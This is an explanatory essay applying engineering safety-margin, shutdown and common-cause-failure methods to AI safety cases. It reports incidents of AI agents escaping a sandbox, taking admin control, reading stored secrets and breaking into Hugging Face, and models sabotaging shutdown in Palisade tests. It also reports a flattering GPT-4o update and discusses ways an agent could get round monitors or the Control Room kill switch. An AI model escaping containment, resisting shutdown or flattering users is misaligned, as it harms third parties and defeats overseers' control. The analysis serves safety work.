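- **Nuclear reactors.** The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, there had been three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate 4 times as high.

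The last comparison is weak. With only three accidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from just below the prediction to about 12 times as high. The count also includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor, while the prediction was for American ones.

The suggested multiples depend on the technology and on how the organisation works:

| Missing risk as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
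|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | A new system with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta rocket, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | A new system with some, but not all, of the conditions in the next row | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights |
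| About 4 | New technology or an untried scale, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, and hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | As above, with extreme time pressure and safety well behind cost or schedule | Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first 75 flights |

These multiples apply only if the known risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have a long operating record and full risk assessments. Benjamin and colleagues say the multiples do not apply if the assessment deliberately left out important sources of risk. A developer who lists two hazards cannot multiply their combined risk by 5 to account for all the others.

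The method also assumes that the missing risk rises and falls with the known risk. This is reasonable for a safety measure with broad effects, such as NASA's inspections of the Shuttle in orbit for damage from any source, but misleading when engineers fix only one listed fault. In the example above, the known risk is 0.2% and the missing risk is 0.8%. If a new valve halves the known risk, the formula also halves the missing risk and gives a total of 0.5%. But the valve may not affect the missing risk, and the true total would then be 0.9%.

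Much of the missing risk in this evidence also came from known hazards. Before the two Shuttle accidents, engineers knew that cold could make the rocket seals fail and that loose foam could damage the spacecraft, but they underestimated both risks. The Shuttle data are therefore better evidence of how far analysts misjudge the hazards they list than of how many they fail to list.

Wortman and Kee argue that nobody can calculate a probability for a failure that depends on an undiscovered fault. The NASA method is consistent with this, because it estimates how wrong past assessments of similar systems were. That estimate is useful only if the new system is similar to the earlier ones. The estimate also gives a way to choose the probability of the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for accidents nobody has listed.

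### Assuming that damage has already happened

Some failures start with damage that no increase in strength would prevent. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. The manufacturer had tested a cabin section at about twice its normal pressure before running fatigue tests on it. Investigators later concluded that the pressure test had left the section more resistant to fatigue than a real aircraft, which made the fatigue results misleading.

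Aircraft engineers now also use damage tolerance, which means designing a structure so that it stays safe when damaged until someone finds the damage. They assume a part already contains a crack, calculate how fast it would grow and schedule inspections to find it in time. For example, if inspectors can see a crack after 10,000 flights and it becomes dangerous after 30,000, an inspection every 10,000 flights gives them at least two chances to find it.

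An engineer does not need to know whether corrosion, a dropped tool or a manufacturing defect started a crack, but still has to predict where cracks would be dangerous and how they grow. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost part of its roof in flight when many small cracks joined. The designers had expected the surrounding structure to stop a single large crack.

### Removing a column on paper

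Building engineers apply a similar idea to collapse. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a tower block in London, blew out the supporting walls of one flat. A whole corner of the building then collapsed, killing four people. Under the European standard EN 1991-1-7, engineers can identify a possible accident, such as a gas explosion or a lorry hitting a column, and design for its force. They can also limit how far a local failure spreads, whatever causes it.

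One way to limit the spread is the alternate-path method:

1. The engineer removes one column from a model of the building.
2. The engineer calculates whether the remaining structure can carry the load by another path.
3. If too much of the building would collapse, the engineer changes the design.
4. The engineer restores the column and repeats the check for each of the others.

For a block of flats or offices between 5 and 15 storeys, the standard recommends limiting the collapse to 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two neighbouring floors.

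The column-removal check can be demanding, because removing a column between two 6-metre spans leaves one span of 12 metres. In a simple, evenly loaded beam, the bending effect rises with the square of the span, so doubling the span makes the effect four times as large. The standard lets the engineer assume a lower load for this check than for normal use, because the building is unlikely to be full when an accident happens.

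The column-removal method does not specify what causes the damage, but it assumes that only one column is lost at a time. A real event may destroy several, and a building that can survive the loss of any one column may not survive the loss of three. Investigators of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing concluded that the blast destroyed one main column and probably caused two more to fail. Those columns supported a large beam that carried other columns above it, and about half the building collapsed.

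If a building cannot survive the loss of a particular column, the engineer can strengthen that column instead. The recommended design pressure is 34 kilonewtons per square metre. British engineers adopted this figure after the Ronan Point gas explosion, so a rule meant for accidents of any cause relies here on one specific accident.

Connecting the parts of a building more strongly helps them share the load after a small failure, but after a large one the falling part may pull down the rest. In 2024, engineers in Valencia reported testing a possible solution in a full-size two-storey building, with connections designed to hold after a small failure but separate after a large one. When they removed enough columns to make one corner collapse, the rest of the building remained standing.

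For the largest buildings, the European standard also calls for a systematic risk assessment that considers both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards. This follows the weak version of the substitution argument, although the standard cannot list the unforeseeable hazards.

### Restoring cooling after any loss of power

Nuclear regulators used a similar approach after the March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. The operator had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water rose to about 14. Three reactors melted down because there wasn't enough power to cool them.

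In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing all normal and backup alternating-current power, along with their usual source of cooling water. The industry's programme, FLEX, starts from that situation rather than from a list of possible causes. Operators first use installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more equipment within about a day.

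Portable equipment mainly shortens *T*, the time until somebody restores cooling, and it works for an earthquake, a storm or an electrical fault nobody predicted. But the equipment has to survive the event. The engineer must decide how high a flood the storage building should withstand, and check whether workers could reach it and whether the connection points would still be usable.

The Commission's staff had proposed protecting the equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that plant operators identified when they reassessed their sites after Fukushima. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop that requirement from the final rule. The rule requires reasonable protection against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis, the conditions the plant was originally designed to withstand. Regulators can still require more at individual plants. Where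 they do not, a flood above the design level could disable both the permanent and the portable generators.

FLEX is also much less useful when the problem is not a loss of equipment. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators had power and working pumps. Misleading instruments led them to reduce the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted.

### What a margin could mean for an AI model

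There are no agreed units for the load on an AI model or for its strength. A developer can set a capability threshold below a known danger, but the gap between the two on a benchmark is not a safety factor, because halving a test score does not halve the harm. A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests in tests is not ten times as strong as one that refuses 99%, since rephrasing a request may defeat both.

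A margin makes more sense for parts of the system that developers can count. Suppose the company with the coding agent expects known faults to damage 5 projects a day and has enough staff and backups to restore 50, a safety factor of 10. The agent's unidentified fault harms 2 sessions a day, so if each one damages a project, the team has to restore 7 in total. Even if that fault were 20 times as common, the total would be 45, which the team could still handle. The company doesn't need to know the cause, but the margin covers only damage that somebody notices and the team can reverse.

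The NASA method is harder to transfer. Developers of new models often work quickly, with new technology and at an untried scale, as in the lower rows of the table. But they have no estimate from a full risk assessment to multiply, and no similar systems with a long, stable record. Using the factor of 10 from early Soviet rockets would therefore give a figure that looks precise but lacks supporting evidence.

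A company could collect its own evidence for common, minor harms. Before each release, it would predict the number of harmful sessions per million, then compare that with the number it later found. If it predicted 10 and found 40, *K* for that release would be 4. After several releases, it could apply the largest *K* so far to its next prediction. This would correct for a tendency to underestimate harm, but it would help little in estimating the risk of a rare disaster that none of the earlier models had caused.

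Damage tolerance may be easier to apply because it does not need a common unit. A reviewer can remove one protection on paper, without explaining why it failed, and check what still limits the harm. For the coding agent with one credential per project and no permission to publish, the check might look like this:

| What the reviewer removes | What still limits the harm | What the reviewer finds |
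|---|---|---|
| The model's good behaviour | The credential and the person who reviews each draft | One session can damage only one project directly |
| The person's attention to the draft | The project's automatic tests | Faulty code can reach customers if it passes the tests |
| The credential's limit to one project | Backups of every project | The company can restore deleted files but cannot undo a leak |

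The second row is like a structural column that the building cannot safely lose. The company could add an independent review or release each change to a few of the customer's users first. The reviewer had to recognise that the system depended on that person, but did not need to know whether the person was tired, rushed or misled by the agent.

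## Staged access, shutdown and rollback

A spare column or a backup keeps a failure from getting worse, but somebody still has to notice the damage and deal with it. A developer who cannot foresee a fault can at least release the system to a few people first, and prepare to stop it and restore what it damaged if something goes wrong.

### The delays before a stop

A response has four steps. Somebody detects the problem, decides to stop the system, stops it, and repairs the damage. Detecting, deciding and stopping make up *T* in the harm formula, so the harm before the stop is:

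*N* × *q* × *h* × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

The coding agent's unidentified fault harms 2 sessions a day. If the company takes 25 days to detect it, a day to decide what to do and a day to stop the agent, the fault harms 54 sessions. Halving the stopping time would save 1 session, while halving the detection time would save 25. A developer should measure each delay separately, because a faster off switch helps little if most of the delay comes from detection.

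### When a small release limits the harm

Staged access reduces *N*, but whether it reduces the harm depends on how the company learns of the fault.

Suppose the company acts only after five users have complained, and users report 1 in 10 harmed sessions. The fault then harms 50 sessions on average before the company acts. At full release, it harms two sessions a day, so this takes 25 days. If the company releases the agent to 1% of its users, the fault harms 0.02 sessions a day, so it still harms 50 sessions on average before the company acts, but over 2,500 days, or almost seven years.

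Now suppose the company learns of the fault after 30 days regardless of how many people use the agent, perhaps because another company with the same underlying model announces it. In that time, the fault harms 60 sessions at full release and an average of 0.6 at 1% release.

| How the company detects the fault | Harmed at full release | Harmed at 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| Five reports, with one report for every 10 harmed sessions | 50 in 25 days | 50 in 2,500 days |
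| An announcement on day 30 | 60 | 0.6 |

Staging reduces the harm before detection only when detection takes a fixed time. If the company needs *k* reports to detect a problem and users report a fraction *f* of the harm, the harm before detection is *k* / *f*, regardless of the number of users. Staging still reduces the harm during later delays. If the company takes two days to decide to stop and then do so, 4 more harmful sessions occur at full release, compared with 0.04 at 1% release.

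Even when detection takes a fixed time, the company has to keep the release small for long enough. If it opens the agent to everyone after 14 days and the announcement comes on day 30, the fault harms about 32 sessions, nearly all of them in the last 16 days.

A first stage with no reported harm is also weak evidence of safety. In 30 days at 1% release, the company has only about a 6% chance of receiving a report of this fault. Even if it could detect every harmed session and found none among the 30,000 it ran, the statistical rule used earlier would put *q* below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 10 harmed sessions a day at full release. Early users may also differ from later ones. Professional programmers who volunteer for a trial will probably spot bad code sooner than beginners, and may never make the requests that trigger the fault.

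Supporters of staging can reply that a company can watch a small group much more closely. If it inspected every early session, recognised 8 harms in 10 and stopped at the first it recognised, the fault would cause harm in an average of 1.25 sessions instead of 50. Finding the fault would take about two months. This is a good reason to stage a release, but the benefit comes from the inspection and depends on the inspectors recognising the harm.

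Staging is most useful against faults that are frequent and obvious. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The fault was obvious as soon as a computer installed the update, so a first stage of 1% would have revealed it while affecting far fewer machines. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for updates of this type.

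### From May to July 2026 at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests, and the incident shows how long the delays can be. They got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually becomes a message board |
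| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. At around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and they take it offline |
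| 7 July | The tests resume, with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, and by now it has blocked new runs of the test |

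Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took about eleven and a half days to detect the activity and another five and a half hours to begin stopping it, so detection took up 98% of the total time. But OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the same kind of test. If that alert counts as detection, the company spent 22 days deciding what to do.

Different starting points for the delay suggest different remedies. A better monitor would shorten the delay counted from 8 July, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the monitor worked and the staff let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

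In the hours between the last alert and the stop, agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine that hosted one of their servers.

Stopping the models also took more than one action. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left for others to find, so repair included removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 of the package server's repositories, which they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found key material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

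### The replay

OpenAI has since built a larger monitoring system and tested it on a recording of the July incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Given that timing, this was probably the escape on the night of 9 July, almost two days after agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

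The replay is evidence that the new system can recognise behaviour of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that the system can recognise an unlisted hazard, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it tested the system. The replay also cannot show what the staff would have done after the alert, and in June they had decided to carry on.

The new system looks for a wider range of signs than a network alarm does. According to Business Today, it first checks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole record of a run to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI says it reviews whole records because a long-running agent can take many actions that look acceptable separately, so checking them one at a time no longer reveals what the agent is trying to do.

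### A fast alarm and a slow stop in September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering. This incident led OpenAI to move training offline. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

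| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From reaching the internet to the alert | About 11.5 days | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the stop | About 5.5 hours until responders began stopping the tests | About 2.5 hours |

Detection was about 1,100 times faster in September, but the time from the alert to the stop only roughly halved. Once detection is quick, deciding and stopping can therefore become the longest part of a response. The comparison does not measure how much the monitor improved, because these were two different incidents.

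OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is useful against unlisted hazards because staff don't have to work out what is wrong before stopping. Laboratories that put unknown microbes in high containment by default follow similar reasoning. The rule was already in place in September, but the run continued for about two hours beyond the 30 minutes.

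Pausing early is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. If a pause costs $20,000 and would prevent $2 million of damage from a real breach, staff should pause whenever they think the chance of a breach is above 1%. They will therefore stop many harmless runs, and if that happens often enough, they may begin to ignore the alarms. A fixed rule for when to pause gives them less room to do so. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

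### The delay that Control Room shortens

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Any job that involves AI agents must have an approved safety case.
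2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for that job.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds. To handle the volume of requests, the system briefly reuses recent permissions, so a job may keep receiving output until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

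The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time a monitor takes to notice a problem and the time people take to decide. In July, almost all of the delay came before anyone gave an order. In September, Control Room might have kept the automatic stop from failing and perhaps prevented some of the confusion that followed, but OpenAI has not said how much of the two and a half hours each took. Diario TI adds that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

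Stopping the faulty coding agent in 35 seconds instead of a day protects about 2 sessions from harm, a small gain compared with the 50 sessions the fault harms before anyone detects it. A quick stop matters much more when harm accumulates fast. An agent that deletes ten files a second would delete 350 files in 35 seconds and 864,000 in a day.

Control Room is a hazard-agnostic safeguard. It acts on the model's output, so the person giving the order does not have to know what the model is doing wrong. It also does not rely on the research code, which many teams write and often change. If Control Room itself breaks down, the engines fail closed, meaning they refuse every request. The drawback is that one fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's research at once.

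Control Room does not stop everything an agent has started. ETV Bharat notes that the job's code keeps running after the model's output stops, so a program the agent wrote and launched earlier could continue. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says its service for customers is more centralised and already has ways to withdraw a model.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

An update to ChatGPT tested rollback at a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the product's standard model. Users soon found that it flattered them and praised poor ideas. OpenAI later wrote that it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

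According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole response took around four days.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version, which was less prone to flattery. OpenAI could replace the model for every user because it ran on OpenAI's own computers. The company had not needed to list flattery as a hazard to keep the old version.

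Finding the fault did depend on knowing what to look for. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked specifically for flattery, and the company went ahead. The trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people, so a longer trial with the same measure might have made the company more confident in the faulty version.

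Restoring the old model also could not undo decisions that people had made on the new one's advice. OpenAI had said a month earlier that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days meant a great many conversations. Nobody knows how much harm those conversations did.

People can also become attached to a model, which makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A company that expects such complaints may hesitate to withdraw a model it has doubts about.

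### Harm that nobody can recall

What a company can do about harm that has already happened depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged files | Restore a backup | Work done since the backup, and files it did not cover |
| Stolen passwords or keys | Replace them | Anything the thief did or copied before the replacement |
| Leaked private data | Ask people to delete it | Copies the company does not know about |
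| Completed payments | Ask the bank to recover the money | Money that the recipient has moved on |
| Published model weights | Stop offering the download | Every copy that somebody has already made |
| Deaths | Prevent more | The whole loss |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the company had already replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it, so the agents could no longer use them. But the agents had also copied private source code and put portions of other private data in public folders, and replacing credentials has no effect on those copies.

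Model weights are particularly hard to recall because a copy works as well as the original. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download, so the first stage became a full release that Meta could not reverse. Staging limits *N* only while the developer controls access, so a developer who wants to stage a model's release should first offer it through a service and keep the weights private. A developer who later publishes the weights can't shut down or roll back the downloaded copies, so a safety case should treat publication as a separate decision.

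Backups are also kept for a limited time, so slow detection can make much more of the damage permanent. Suppose the coding agent's fault silently corrupts files and the company keeps backups for 14 days. At full release, the company detects the fault after 25 days and can restore the roughly 28 projects damaged in the last 14 days, but not the 22 damaged earlier. At 1% release, the same number of reports take 2,500 days to arrive. The fault again damages about 50 projects, but an average of only 0.28 in the last 14 days, so almost all the damage is permanent. Staging a release without improving detection can therefore make the outcome worse.

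A company can sometimes avoid the problem by delaying when an action becomes final. If an agent's payments wait two days before leaving the bank, and the company can detect a fault and stop the agent within one day, no money goes out. A deleted project can stay in a recovery folder for 60 days. These delays work whatever caused the mistake, provided the company's total response time is shorter than the delay. They do not help with a leaked secret, and customers will not accept them for every task.

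### Who may order a shutdown

A developer may refuse to use a working off switch, so legislators in California and the United Kingdom have argued over whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026, he ordered a review of the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but did not require companies to install anything.

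The resulting report proposes letting officials shut down AI models in extreme cases. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they could do so if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is for cases where a company refuses to act. The report also proposes requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models. The proposal has no legal force unless legislators adopt it.

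In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, proposed adding a shutdown power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that it would have let a minister close data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding a similar power to the bill in the House of Lords.

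The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). In October the government proposed a narrower amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government's new clause would also let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

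The two sides in Britain were partly arguing about different situations. The government is right that a British order could not stop a model running abroad, and no order anywhere could recall published weights. Supporters of Sobel's amendment were concerned with computers in Britain. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI backed the amendment, said that the country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot switch off a threat on its own soil. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) also reports the criticism that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

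A government power to order a shutdown would mainly shorten the decision to stop, and only when a company had noticed the danger and chosen to continue. OpenAI did not refuse a request to stop in either incident. For most of July it had not noticed the activity, and in September its automatic stop failed. A requirement to practise shutdowns would have been more relevant to the September failure than a power to order them. The strongest argument for the power is a future emergency in which stopping would be very expensive for the developer, making it a poor judge of whether to stop.

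Officials also need to learn of the danger in time. California's report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A report filed at the 48-hour deadline would have arrived too late to stop that escalation, but it could help officials contain a longer incident or prevent the next one.

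### Systems that resist shutdown

All of this assumes that the system stops when somebody tries to shut it down. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported an experiment in which some models did not stop. Palisade gave each model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that in up to 100 runs, OpenAI's Codex Mini sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. Most of the other models complied.

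Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, so they may have put the task first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority. Palisade later found that some newer models still interfered with a shutdown after an explicit instruction not to. A model can do the same damage without wanting to survive if it treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task.

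In Palisade's experiment, the model could edit the program that was supposed to shut it down. A developer can prevent this by putting the switch where the model cannot reach it. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, who argued in September 2025 that a kill switch "has to be built into the hardware". His reason was that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath it works properly.

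Control Room partly removes the need for cooperation, since the engine refuses output whether or not the job cooperates. If an agent disables the service by attacking it, every model stops. An agent could still get around Control Room if it learned to forge a permission or run a model on a computer outside the system. OpenAI says it constantly searches for engines running without Control Room. Whether an agent could get around it is worth testing, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A shutdown drill with a cooperative model shows that the switch works, but a developer who wants to rely on it against an uncooperative model has to run the drill while an agent is trying to keep running.

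## Checking whether the safeguards can fail together

An agent that steals the right password may be able to use it both to switch off a monitor and to block a shutdown, even though each safeguard would still pass its own test. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. A safety case that relies on layers of protection has to show how likely such a failure is, or at least what would cause it.

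### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Suppose a monitor and a sandbox each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared causes. Let *Q* be the chance that a safeguard fails on a given occasion, and *β* (beta) the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other safeguard. Then:

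chance that both fail = ((1 − *β*) × *Q*)² + *β* × *Q*

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers the shared cause. With *Q* at 0.01 and *β* at 10%:

0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

Almost all of the result comes from the second term. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause shrinks only the first term, so it adds very little:

| Number of safeguards | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
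|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |

If 10% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, a hundred safeguards would still fail together 1 time in 1,000. A developer with two safeguards reduces the risk of joint failure far more by cutting that 10% to 1% than by adding a third safeguard.

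The beta factor model is deliberately crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed models, with separate fractions for events that disable two, three or all of the components.

### Where beta values come from

Engineers get beta values mainly from operating records. If a group of plants has recorded 200 pump failures, and 12 of them came from causes that affected several pumps, *β* is 6%. Failures with a shared cause are rare at any one plant, so analysts usually calculate the fraction from many plants' records and combine it with the failure rate of the system they are studying.

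Analysts also have to decide which components to group together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. When its analysts assess a fault in one component, they raise the estimated chance that the others in the group have the same fault. In the NRC's experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the fault's importance.

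Designers of new equipment can use a checklist instead. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives points for measures such as keeping channels physically apart or using different technologies. The total determines *β*, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make decisions and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The points are based on expert judgement about familiar equipment.

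AI developers have no comparable record of safeguard failures and no accepted checklist, so any *β* for a sandbox and a monitor is an assumption. A reviewer should ask to see the result for several values. Whatever *β* is, two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone, which for the monitor and the sandbox is 1 in 100. A developer who claims a lower figure needs evidence about shared causes of failure.

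### Twenty-seven programs, many of the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts that wear out at different times make a system more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not follow for software, because its faults come from design.

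Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately from one specification, which earlier researchers had used and Knight and Leveson had corrected. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

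The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But they often failed together:

| | Independence predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which two or more programs failed | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Cases in which three or more programs failed | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

The predictions in the table are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written across the country at the University of California failed on all of them.

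About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and remembered only one of the two arrangements that count. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification for these faults.

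The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally rejected the assumption of independence only for this application, and had not claimed that multiple versions are useless.

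### One flood and twelve generators

Hardware safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. The available ones started as intended after the 2011 earthquake, but less than an hour later the tsunami left only one supplying power. Twelve independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, would coincide about once in 10^24 occasions.

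Most of the generators stood low in the buildings and relied on seawater pumps on the shore for cooling. The operator had some variety, because three generators were air-cooled. Two of these were in a separate building and survived the flood, but they were useless because the water had ruined the basement electrical panels that would have carried their power. The third stood on higher ground with working panels, and staff used it to keep two of the reactors cool.

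The air-cooled generators were not a separate layer of protection. An engineer who compared only the generators would have missed this, because seeing it required following the cables down to the basement.

### Language models that make the same errors

Developers often use one language model to check another, so it matters how much the models' mistakes overlap. Cheap code from language models has also revived interest in running many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models, which is evidence against treating models as independent.

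Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on a larger scale. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They then asked how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
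|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Suppose a company runs two models and investigates whenever they disagree. If their errors were random, the models would disagree on about 67 of every 100 Helm questions that both get wrong. At the observed rate, they would disagree on only 40, and the company would accept the other 60 wrong answers.

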